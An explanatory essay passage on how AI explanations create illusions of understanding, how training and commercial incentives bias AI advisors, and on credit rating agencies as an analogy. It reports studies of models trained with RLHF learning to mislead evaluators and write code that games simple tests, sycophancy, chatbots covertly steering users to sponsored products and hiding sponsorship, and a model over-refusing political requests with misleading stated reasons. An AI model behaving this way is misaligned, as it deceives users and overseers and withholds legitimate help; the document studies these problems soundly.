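The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism better than they do, until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

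People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists some suggested reasons. People who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together. People also get little practice explaining complex things and find it hard to say what a complete explanation would contain. A claimant who knows that the office looks at medical reports, forms and dates could easily make the first mistake, because he can name everything that matters without knowing that the date alone can get his claim rejected.

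The drop in ratings may only partly reflect people discovering an illusion. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, object that people may draw on different kinds of knowledge for the two ratings. In later experiments, trying to explain how a zipper works also led people to report knowing less about how snow forms, so part of the drop could be a general loss of confidence.

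### Clarity as a signal to stop asking

Nobody can investigate everything, so people need a quick way to decide that they have thought enough. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, proposes that they often treat confusion as a reason to continue and clarity, the feeling that goes with understanding, as a reason to stop. This is usually sensible, but an idea can feel clear to people who don't understand it, and they may then stop before asking the question that would have exposed its flaws.

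The feeling of understanding comes partly from fluency, or how easily people take in information. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or in a more legible font. Nguyen cites Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who calculated that fluency is a good guide to truth when people meet more true statements than false ones. Fluency can also be a clue to a person's competence, since a student who hasn't understood income averaging will probably stumble when explaining it. But a language model can describe a nonexistent rule about as smoothly as a real one. If an advisor is usually right, believing whatever reads well will usually work, but no better than believing everything the advisor writes.

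People can learn to distrust fluency when their mistakes are obvious. In Nguyen's example, engineers know their theory of bridge-building is wrong if their bridges keep falling down. Someone with a wrong theory of the benefits office may get no such signal, because he can blame a lost appeal on a bad judge. Nguyen is mainly concerned with people who manufacture clarity on purpose, such as promoters of conspiracy theories, but argues that bureaucratic scores and rankings can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work.

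In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett similarly warned that scientists who rely on AI tools may come to believe they understand more about the world than they do. Besides the illusion of explanatory depth, they describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis but are considering only those that AI can help them test. A welfare lawyer could have the same illusion if her advisor listed five possible reasons for a refusal but omitted the real one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access gets easier.

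### Chatbot answers and reasoning traces

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in explanations of AI before chatbots were in wide use. They asked 107 people online to work out how software predicted which borrowers would default on a loan. After studying 16 loan requests and the software's predictions, participants rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 on average. They then saw a table showing how much each detail, such as the number of dependants, had raised or lowered the predicted risk, and their average rating rose to 4.75. But when asked to predict the software's output in eight questions, they averaged only 2.66 correct answers, while guessing would have averaged 1.86. After seeing their results, they cut their average rating to 3.64, below where it had been before the explanations. The explanations may still have helped, since the study had no comparison group that took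 the test without them.

A newer experiment, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, tested whether it matters that an explanation comes from a chatbot. 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. Before predicting, one group asked a customised ChatGPT whose answers the researchers had controlled in advance. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. The chatbot group had the largest gap between prediction and later self-rating, and wrote less accurate explanations than the group that received the texts directly.

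Both groups had the same texts, so fluent writing can't explain the difference between them. Perhaps students read less carefully when they feel they could ask the chatbot again, or perhaps typing a question made them feel they had done some of the work. The groups had only about 34 students each, so the result needs replicating. But if it is replicated, an AI advisor would have to explain things better than a leaflet does to leave people equally well informed.

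Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, studied whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people. They gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, along with an AI that got five right. Participants had to consult the AI on every problem but chose their own answers. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw its full reasoning before pressing a button to reveal the answer. Afterwards, participants estimated how many problems they had solved, with a small bonus for getting the number exactly right.

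| What the AI showed | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 3.83 |
| Full reasoning, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 3.80 |

All three groups were overconfident, and people's estimates of their scores barely correlated with their actual scores (about 0.1 or less in each group). Most of this overconfidence can't have come from explanations, because people who saw only answers overestimated their scores by 1.74 problems.

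The fairest comparison is between the answer-only and summary groups, because both used the same model, GPT-5. People who saw summaries trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use, but they solved no more problems. They also overestimated their scores slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that the summaries made people more overconfident.

The group that saw the full reasoning solved the fewest problems and overestimated its performance the most. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the fluent reasoning may have created an illusion of understanding. But this group's estimates were no higher than the others'. It overestimated more because its members did worse and didn't notice. This group also used a different model, because GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the length of the reasoning may not explain the lower scores. Not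 noticing is still a serious problem, since a caseworker who doesn't realize that her decisions get worse when she uses an advisor has no reason to stop using it.

Participants also rated how much they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when working with AI. Those who reported doing more of this overestimated their scores slightly more, so an advisor can't identify careful users by asking whether they are careful.

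### An AI that explains charts about another AI

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), the AI's task was much closer to an advisor's, because it explained how other AI models had reached their predictions. Developers often use charts to do this, such as charts that rank the factors that matter most to a model's judgements of credit risk, or that highlight the areas of a photograph that led a model to reject a circuit board. Non-specialists often find these charts hard to read. The researchers took seven of them from published work and gave each one to GPT-5.6 Sol, along with background on the model behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a short explanation of how to read the chart, what it showed and what it meant in practice.

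The researchers recruited 128 participants online in August 2026. Each participant saw all seven charts twice, once with the AI's explanations and once with only a brief description of the task, the data and the type of chart. The researchers randomised which came first. After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

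With the explanations, the average rating for understanding rose by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and the rating for trust rose by 0.26 points, to 4.01. The first increase is equivalent to about a third of the ratings going up by one step. Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts. The increases were slightly larger among the 75 of 128 people who passed all the attention and honesty checks. An earlier round with 63 other people and explanations from an older model, GPT-4o, produced increases of 0.43 and 0.30.

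The explanations very probably made people *feel* that they understood the models better. The experiment can't show whether their understanding improved, because nobody had to predict a model's output or find an error. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their findings fit either a real improvement in understanding or an illusion of it.

The explanation of the circuit board chart shows how both could be true. Readers learn from it that yellow marks the areas that most influenced the model and blue those that had little influence. They also learn, correctly, that the chart shows where the model detected a fault but not why the fault occurred. Someone who absorbed all this would understand the chart much better but still know very little about how the model works, which was the subject of the rating. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes how easily people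 confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing its mechanism. For example, a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to connect a phone to it, not learn about radio waves. Some participants may similarly have rated how well they could use the chart rather than how well they understood the model.

The rise in trust is even harder to interpret. The circuit board explanation ends with a statement that such charts had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, because the researchers' prompt asked for any relevant accuracy improvements. Readers could reasonably trust the system more after seeing those figures without understanding it any better. The models' predictions were also the same with and without the explanations. Whether extra trust helps or harms depends on whether the prediction is right, and the study didn't measure false trust, so it can't show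 whether people trusted the right predictions.

Truss and colleagues report that nearly all of the rise in trust (0.24 points) was statistically linked to the rise in perceived understanding. The analysis used only people's ratings of their own understanding, so it doesn't show that their trust came from actual understanding, as it should. Participants also rated trust and understanding together on the same scale, so someone who simply liked the explanations could have rated both higher. Truss and colleagues accept that the link doesn't establish a cause. Even if people did trust the models more because they felt they understood, that trust would be only as well founded as the feeling.

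The circuit board explanation is about 200 words long and would take most people more than half a minute to read. Yet participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. They probably skimmed the text, or read it instead of studying the chart.

Ratings rose most among people who said they rarely used tools for explaining AI. These people have the most to gain from an advisor but may be the least able to notice a bad explanation. The self-reports are a little doubtful, since 59% of participants said they used such tools at least weekly, which seems very high for people recruited from the general public. Some may have thought the question was about chatbots.

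The lending experiment by Chromik and colleagues is a reason to take the possibility of an illusion seriously. Their online participants also felt they understood more after seeing explanations, but their sense of understanding fell below its starting level once they saw how few of the software's predictions they had guessed correctly. Truss and colleagues could test for an illusion by giving some participants an explanation with the meanings of the colours reversed. If those participants' ratings of understanding rose as much as everyone else's, the ratings would mostly reflect how well the text read.

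### Textbooks, encouragement and quizzes

Human experts and textbooks produce the same illusion. Rozenblit and Keil's participants overestimated their knowledge of zippers two decades before ChatGPT, and *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes learners as generally overestimating what they have learned. It would therefore be unfair to reject AI advisors for a fault that lecturers share. But the study of 102 students suggests that the illusion may be worse with a chatbot than with the same words on a page. AI advisors would also clearly explain far more things than textbooks cover, so people could feel that they understood many systems they would once have known they didn't.

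Feeling that one understands may also lead to further learning. A woman who thinks official decisions are beyond her may never open her file, and a clear first explanation could give her the confidence to try. If Nguyen is right, the same explanation could also persuade her that she has read enough. The experiments described here can't show which effect is stronger, because they didn't track whether people went on learning.

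Some evidence supports asking the AI for a quiz. Chromik and colleagues' online participants hardly changed their ratings of their own understanding after writing out how the lending software worked, or after answering the eight questions. Their ratings fell by a full point only when they saw the correct answers. In a second group, 40 people spent longer on similar tasks under a researcher's supervision, and writing an explanation was enough to lower their average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. So a quiz can correct overconfidence, at least if people get their results or put in some effort.

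People who feel confident are unlikely to ask for a quiz, so an advisor may have to offer one. Fernandes and colleagues recommend prompting people to set out their own reasoning before they see the AI's. Few seem to do this unprompted. Only 21% of the people who saw the AI's full reasoning, and 29% of those who saw summaries, described working out their own answer first and comparing it with the AI's.

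A quiz also needs correct answers. Chromik and colleagues took theirs from the lending software, but an advisor that had missed the benefits office's 60-day rule would leave it out of the quiz. The claimant could get every question right and become more confident in an appeal that will fail. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists expose their own illusions through preregistration, recording their predictions before they see the data. A welfare lawyer could do much the same by writing down what she expects the office to decide in her next 20 cases, then comparing her predictions with the decisions.

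## What AI advisors are trained and paid to produce

A claimant who has been refused benefits will probably rate an AI advisor's explanation highly if he feels that he understands the decision, whether or not the explanation is true. Companies train their models partly on such ratings, so explanations that merely feel clear could become more common. Companies also need their advisors to make money, and the people who pay for an advisor may not be the ones who need an accurate account of the benefits office.

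### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes several answers to a question and people choose the one they prefer. Asking people about every answer would be too expensive, so the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then answers many more questions, and the company adjusts it to produce more of the answers that the reward model scores highly.

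Suppose an advisor writes two explanations of a refusal. The real reason was the office's unlawful 60-day rule, but the refusal letter cites missing medical evidence. One explanation describes the rule and its conflict with the letter, but is a little hard to follow. The other repeats the letter's reason and reads smoothly. A rater who could look up the real reason would choose the true explanation, and training on her choices would make the model more accurate. A rater who can't look it up will probably choose the one that reads better and agrees with the letter. The reward model learns this preference, and the language model learns to satisfy it, even if nobody at the company wants that.

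*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write their own tests for it. "Wrong answers accepted" in the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

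| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading: predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the training, people approved of the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be right. In one version of the reading task, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. The reading model had become better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests people tended to write but failed the full set.

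Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the harm came from rewarding a proxy for correctness, and RLHF works well with a better reward. The models are old and very small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes. But the evaluators could at least check answers against the passage, while a claimant has nothing comparable.

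Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. A company could try training advisors similarly, by rewarding explanations that help readers predict the office's decisions on new claims. That would require access to the office's software and cost much more than asking readers whether an explanation helped. But readers' answers are a poor guide, since participants in Palod and colleagues' study found one-sided arguments more helpful than the AI's own reasoning.

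### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, is well documented in recent models. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly push OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini towards wrong answers, and its accuracy was 59.6%. When they instructed it to put accuracy before agreement, its accuracy under the same pressure rose to 81.9%. A claimant who is sure that his claim was refused over medical evidence could push an advisor into agreeing with him in the same way.

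Newer evidence suggests that training on human preferences, which researchers have usually blamed for sycophancy, is at most part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, they were already about as sycophantic on average as the finished versions. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

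This weakens the case against using human raters more than the case against training for approval. Developers choose the example answers, and may take some from other models trained on people's preferences. The sycophancy tests don't measure whether people find a model's wrong answers convincing, so they don't contradict Wen and colleagues' findings.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, found that people only slightly favoured answers that validated the user, and often did so when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, clearly favoured the more agreeable answer. Annotators recruited across five countries for a different dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company can therefore reduce sycophancy by choosing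 its raters and their instructions carefully.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from personalisation. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This is a problem for teaching advisors like those Kim and colleagues propose, because knowing what a claimant believes could help an advisor correct his mistakes but could also lead the advisor to confirm them.

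### Paid recommendations

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would show ads to people who use ChatGPT for free or on its $8-a-month plan, as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune. By the end of August, the ad business was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company says it labels the ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence those answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system in which a language model interprets the conversation and proposes suitable ads.

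None of this shows that advertisers have changed what ChatGPT tells people. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that, as of May, no publicly documented product disclosed an open auction for placing sponsored content inside an answer. But there is an opportunity for bias, and experiments show that it would take little to use it.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. Hidden instructions suggested, but did not require, that the models favour airlines that paid the company a commission. Given a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models rarely lied about the flights, but in another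 test Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time and GPT-5.1 89% of the time.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured how such instructions affect people. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, an increase that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to persuade, the share rose to 61.2%. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books lowered this only to 55.5%, a drop that could also be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide its persuasion, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and only 14.6% noticed any steering.

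ChatGPT's labelled ads are more like the neutral listing, which had little effect, than the persuasive chatbot. But the two chatbots in the experiment differed mainly in their instructions, which a company could change overnight without most users noticing.

Users have some defences. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short requests that people could add to their questions, and the best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table helps someone choosing a flight because it puts the prices side by side. It helps less when a claimant asks why the office refused him, because he has no list of competing explanations to put in it.

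OpenAI is also testing advisors that openly represent a seller. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, people who click on an ad can start a conversation with a "Sponsored Agent" for that business. The sponsor's interest is obvious, but labels had a weak effect in the e-book experiment, which suggests that knowing about that interest may not protect people much.

### Owners and governments

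An AI advisor's owner can influence its answers without being paid to do so. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI said the model did this to align itself with the company, and changed its instructions. This is a documented case of bias towards an owner, although xAI presented it as an accident.

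An advisor may also belong to the company whose system it explains. States United's researchers, for example, asked Google's AI search why Google had stopped summarising election questions. A benefits office could easily buy its claims software and its public chatbot from one supplier. That supplier would have the best access to the software's records, so its chatbot could be the best-informed advisor available. But the supplier might lose the contract if the chatbot told claimants about the 60-day rule. This conflict of interest doesn't mean the chatbot would mislead anyone, but claimants would have trouble finding out if it did.

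The evidence of political bias is better. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of those about places that don't, such as Chile and the United Kingdom. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where Thai and Saudi law doesn't apply. Meta funds the board (The Next Web, *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*) and made one of the ten models.

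The models' stated reasons for refusing were often misleading too. A Claude Sonnet model refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, at least once on the grounds that it couldn't make one about any political leader. It then produced all five flyers criticising Donald Trump. A user who asked only about Xi would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

The cause of this well-documented difference in refusals is unclear. The Oversight Board lists biases in the training data, deliberate restrictions, and interactions between training methods as possible causes. AP's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) raises the possibility that governments shape models indirectly, by influencing the foreign-language text the models learn from. Restrictive laws can't be the whole explanation, because models also refused unusually often when the request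 was about Taiwan, which protects political speech. The study tested whether models would write criticism, so it doesn't show whether they would misdescribe how a government's software works.

Governments can also pressure companies openly. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, sought comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the agency's premise speculative. Such a policy could discourage real distortions, but it could also encourage companies to avoid answers that the current government dislikes.

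### How much a biased advisor can tell someone

People who know that an advisor has an interest can allow for it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much they can then learn. In its model, an advisor knows something that a listener needs to know and can send any message without direct penalty. The listener then decides what to do.

Suppose a minister is deciding what share of claims her office's software should handle. The best share, *s*, depends on how good the software is. Any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and only the advisor knows which is right. The advisor works for the software's supplier and wants the share to be higher than *s* by an amount *b*. If she chooses *a*, the losses are:

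minister: (a − s)²  advisor: (a − s − b)²

Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the minister believed exact figures, the advisor would report 0.6 when the best share was 0.5. She knows this, so she would subtract 0.1 from its report. The advisor would then report 0.7, and she would have to subtract more. No exact figure can be credible, because the advisor would always gain by exaggerating it.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the advisor reports only whether *s* is below or above some cut-off *c*. The minister's best response is the middle of the range she hears, which is c/2 for "below" and (1 + c)/2 for "above". For the advisor to have no reason to lie, it must be indifferent between the two messages when *s* is exactly *c*. The share it wants then, c + b, has to lie halfway between her two responses:

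c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = ½ − 2b

With *b* at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the minister chooses 0.15 or 0.65. When *s* is 0.3, the advisor wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers 0.15 when *s* is lower and 0.65 when *s* is higher, so it does best by truthfully reporting which range *s* is in. By similar reasoning, each range must be 4*b*, or 0.4, wider than the one below it. Three such ranges don't fit between 0 and 1, so the advisor can't credibly say anything more precise.

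As *b* grows, the cut-off falls, reaching zero when *b* is 0.25. The advisor then says "above" however bad the software is, so the minister learns nothing from the message and chooses 0.5.

Biased advice can still be valuable. With *b* at 0.1, the two-part message cuts the minister's expected loss from about 0.083 to 0.031. But this assumes that she knows exactly how biased the advisor is, knows how likely each value of *s* is, and works out what the advisor would say in every case. Under these assumptions, the advice never systematically shifts her decisions toward what the advisor prefers.

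A minister who simply believed the advisor would choose a share up to 0.1 too high every time. Still, her loss would be at most 0.01, less than a third of the well-informed minister's expected loss, because her information would be precise, with only a small error. Trusting a slightly biased advisor can therefore be the better policy for someone who only wants good outcomes. But the advisor would get exactly the share it preferred in almost every case, so the minister would lose her influence over the decision without noticing. If the bias were large, she would also get bad outcomes.

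Most chatbot users are more like the trusting minister. When Salvi and colleagues had chatbots try to persuade people, fewer than one in four of those people reported noticing any bias. Sycophancy is even harder to correct for than a seller's interest, because it pushes each person towards what they already believe.

### Commissions in financial advice

Financial advisers often earn commissions from the companies whose products they recommend. In *How (not) to pay for advice* (2012), the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani accept that commissions can bias advice, but show that when customers are wary, commissions can also give an adviser a reason to find out which product suits each customer. A wary customer won't buy just anything, so the adviser has to find something suitable to earn the commission.

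*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012) presents a model in which commissions make advisers responsive to suppliers' incentives. A company that can supply a product cheaply can afford a higher commission, so advice may shift towards more efficient suppliers. Forcing advisers to disclose commissions, or capping them, can therefore do unintended harm. Ottaviani told Kellogg Insight (*Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*) that disclosure is good policy when a broker's future reputation doesn't matter, but that reputation does matter in most cases.

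These advantages could carry over to an AI that helps people choose a flight or a pension, but not to one that explains a benefits office. A claimant has only one office to deal with, so if that office or its supplier pays for the advisor, the payment can't steer the claimant to a better office, though it can still bias the explanation.

### Reputation, subscriptions and liability

Companies also have reasons to make advisors honest. OpenAI calls protecting people's trust its "North Star", and with more than a billion weekly users, it would have a lot to lose if people learned that advertisers were buying answers. This may well be why it keeps ads separate from its answers.

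However, reputation works only as well as people can detect dishonesty, and it can reward the wrong thing. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with different versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People rated the version that put accuracy first as less trustworthy than the ordinary one, and less respectful and satisfying than any other version. Versions instructed to flatter were rated no better than the ordinary one. So a company may gain little by making its model more sycophantic, but could lose customers by making it less so. The discussions were about matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, so participants had little chance to see the benefits of accuracy. People might come to prefer the blunter version after a few months of advice that turned out to be right, but someone who has lost an appeal, for example, often can't tell whether the advisor was to blame.

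Subscriptions reduce a company's dependence on advertisers, although OpenAI shows ads to subscribers on its cheapest paid plan. The company still benefits from users' approval, since people renew subscriptions to products they like. Incentives also depend on who subscribes. If a benefits office pays for the chatbot that claimants use, the supplier has to satisfy the office, much as credit rating agencies before 2008 depended on fees from the companies whose securities they rated. A trade union or welfare charity could pay for an advisor instead, and would have less reason to protect the office.

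Liability gives companies a strong reason to avoid specific false statements that cost someone money. Wu and colleagues recall that Air Canada had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had invented. Hiding a sponsorship could also break American rules on deceptive advertising. Yang and colleagues mention lawsuits against OpenAI after cases that included a teenager's suicide. But liability gives companies much less reason to avoid omissions. A man who lost his benefits because his advisor never mentioned the 60-day rule would have to show that the advisor should have known about a rule the office was hiding.

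*When Liability is Not Enough* (2022) examines a similar gap in financial advice and finds that when bonuses don't rise steadily with sales, they bias recommendations even between products that are otherwise on an equal footing. For example, an adviser who needs one more sale of a product to earn a bonus has a reason to recommend it to the next customer, whatever that customer needs. In such cases, regulating the payment may work better than waiting for customers to sue. A government could, for instance, forbid a benefits office to pay its chatbot supplier more when fewer claimants appeal.

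## Credit rating agencies as interpreters of opaque securities before 2008

Credit rating agencies publish grades that estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The safest debts get AAA, anything from BBB− up is investment grade, and the rest is speculative, or "junk". Before 2008, investors relied on these grades to buy trillions of dollars of securities that few of them could analyse, and the sellers paid for the grades. Although no AI was involved, this is the best-documented case of people depending on paid interpreters of something they couldn't follow, because investigators later obtained the agencies' emails and researchers the output of one agency's model.

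### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

In summer 2006 the investment bank Goldman Sachs created a security called GSAMP 2006-S5 from $338 million of second mortgages to subprime borrowers, meaning people with weak credit records. Investors bought the right to the repayments in slices called tranches. If borrowers default, the lowest tranche takes the losses until it is worth nothing, then the next one up does. The top tranche, worth $165 million, got the highest grade from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), as The New York Times (2008) reported.

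A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) applies the same method to a pool of bonds, loans or other debts. Some CDO pools included tranches of mortgage securities, which were then divided into tranches again.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain with two bonds how a tranche can be safer than anything in the pool. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting. A junior tranche loses its dollar if either bond defaults. A senior tranche loses its dollar only if both do. If *p* is each bond's chance of default, the senior tranche's chance is:

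P(both default) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The default correlation, ρ, is 0 if the bonds default independently and 1 if they always default together. Coval and colleagues calculate the senior tranche's risk at these two extremes, and the formula gives the values in between. The last column of the table shows the matching grade in the historical default rates that the agency Fitch used, assuming the 10% is a ten-year risk.

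| Default correlation | Junior tranche defaults | Senior tranche defaults | Senior tranche's grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19% | 1% | AA− |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.8% | BBB+ |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% | BBB− |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | BB+ (junk) |

The bonds are equally risky in every row. An investor could know exactly how often such bonds default and still not know whether she was buying something very safe or junk. She would also need to know how often they default *together*, but subprime lending had only recently become common, so there was little history to learn this from. The mortgages in a pool also often came from the same places and years, so a local fall in house prices would hit many of them at once.

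Pooling and tranching securities a second time makes the result more fragile. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs of 100 bonds each, then built a second CDO out of their middle tranches. When each bond had a 5% chance of default, the middle tranche of this second CDO qualified for a AAA rating. At 7.5% it would have been rated BBB−, and at 10% it lost half its expected payoff. The top tranche of an ordinary CDO lost almost no value under the same change, so the danger lay mostly in CDOs built from the tranches of other CDOs. By 2006, structured securities backed 55% of CDOs by value, up from 2.6% in 1998.

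### Who paid, and who had to buy

Investors once paid for ratings, but since the 1970s the companies that issue securities have usually paid. An agency could earn up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage security and up to $750,000 for a CDO, according to *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). The three largest agencies doubled their combined revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year, mostly by rating complex securities. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured finance and 32% from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds.

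Regulations created much of the demand for ratings. The subcommittee's full report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, lists banks, insurers, pension funds and money market funds among the institutions whose purchases depended on ratings. Banks had to hold only half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. A fund manager could want a AAA rating without believing it, because the rating allowed him to buy a security that paid a little more than other AAA debt.

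Credit rating agencies had rated corporate bonds for about a century, and they used the same letters for the new structured products, so the trust they had earned on bonds carried over. But less than 1% of corporate bond issues were rated AAA, compared with roughly 60% of structured products. The chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, said that Moody's gave its top rating to more than 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 (quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*).

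The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the credit rating agencies. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a huge position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have attracted his attention. In the terms used for AI advisors, he accepted a belief on trust, without understanding. He had no way to predict what the securities would do if house prices fell, and their high rating gave him a reason not to ask.

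### How honest agencies can produce inflated ratings

Tom McGuire, a former head of Moody's ratings business, said that a bank paid for a rating only if it got the grade it wanted, and could otherwise adjust the deal or try a competitor. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that such ratings shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency is unbiased.

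Published ratings can be inflated even when nobody lies. Suppose each agency, independently, is equally likely to grade a security one notch too high or one notch too low. If a bank asks two agencies and publishes the higher grade, that grade is too low only when both agencies err downwards, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average it is half a notch too high. With three agencies, it is three-quarters of a notch too high. If the security is so complex that the agencies are off by three notches instead of one, the average inflation rises to one and a half notches with two agencies and two and a quarter with three.

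Issuers had been paying for ratings for decades without obvious harm. To explain the timing, Skreta and Veldkamp argue that shopping for ratings was hardly worth the trouble while securities were simple and agencies mostly agreed, but became worthwhile once securities grew complex. An investor could correct for this shopping if she knew how many agencies the bank had approached, but the bank didn't have to tell her.

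Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, add agencies that may inflate ratings on purpose and investors who take ratings at face value. An agency weighs its fee against the business it would lose if the inflation were exposed. For example, if exposure would cost it $20 million, inflating a rating for a $750,000 fee is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 3.75%. Issuers will pay more for a good rating when more investors trust it. In a boom, few borrowers default, so inflated ratings stay hidden for longer. Bolton and colleagues therefore predict more inflation when more investors are trusting, and more in booms than in recessions. They also find that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a single one, because issuers can shop between them for a better rating.

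The two models matter for AI advisors because they call for different remedies. Shopping for favorable ratings would continue even if each interpreter were more honest, and banning it would not keep a single interpreter from inflating its own grades.

### What the investigations found

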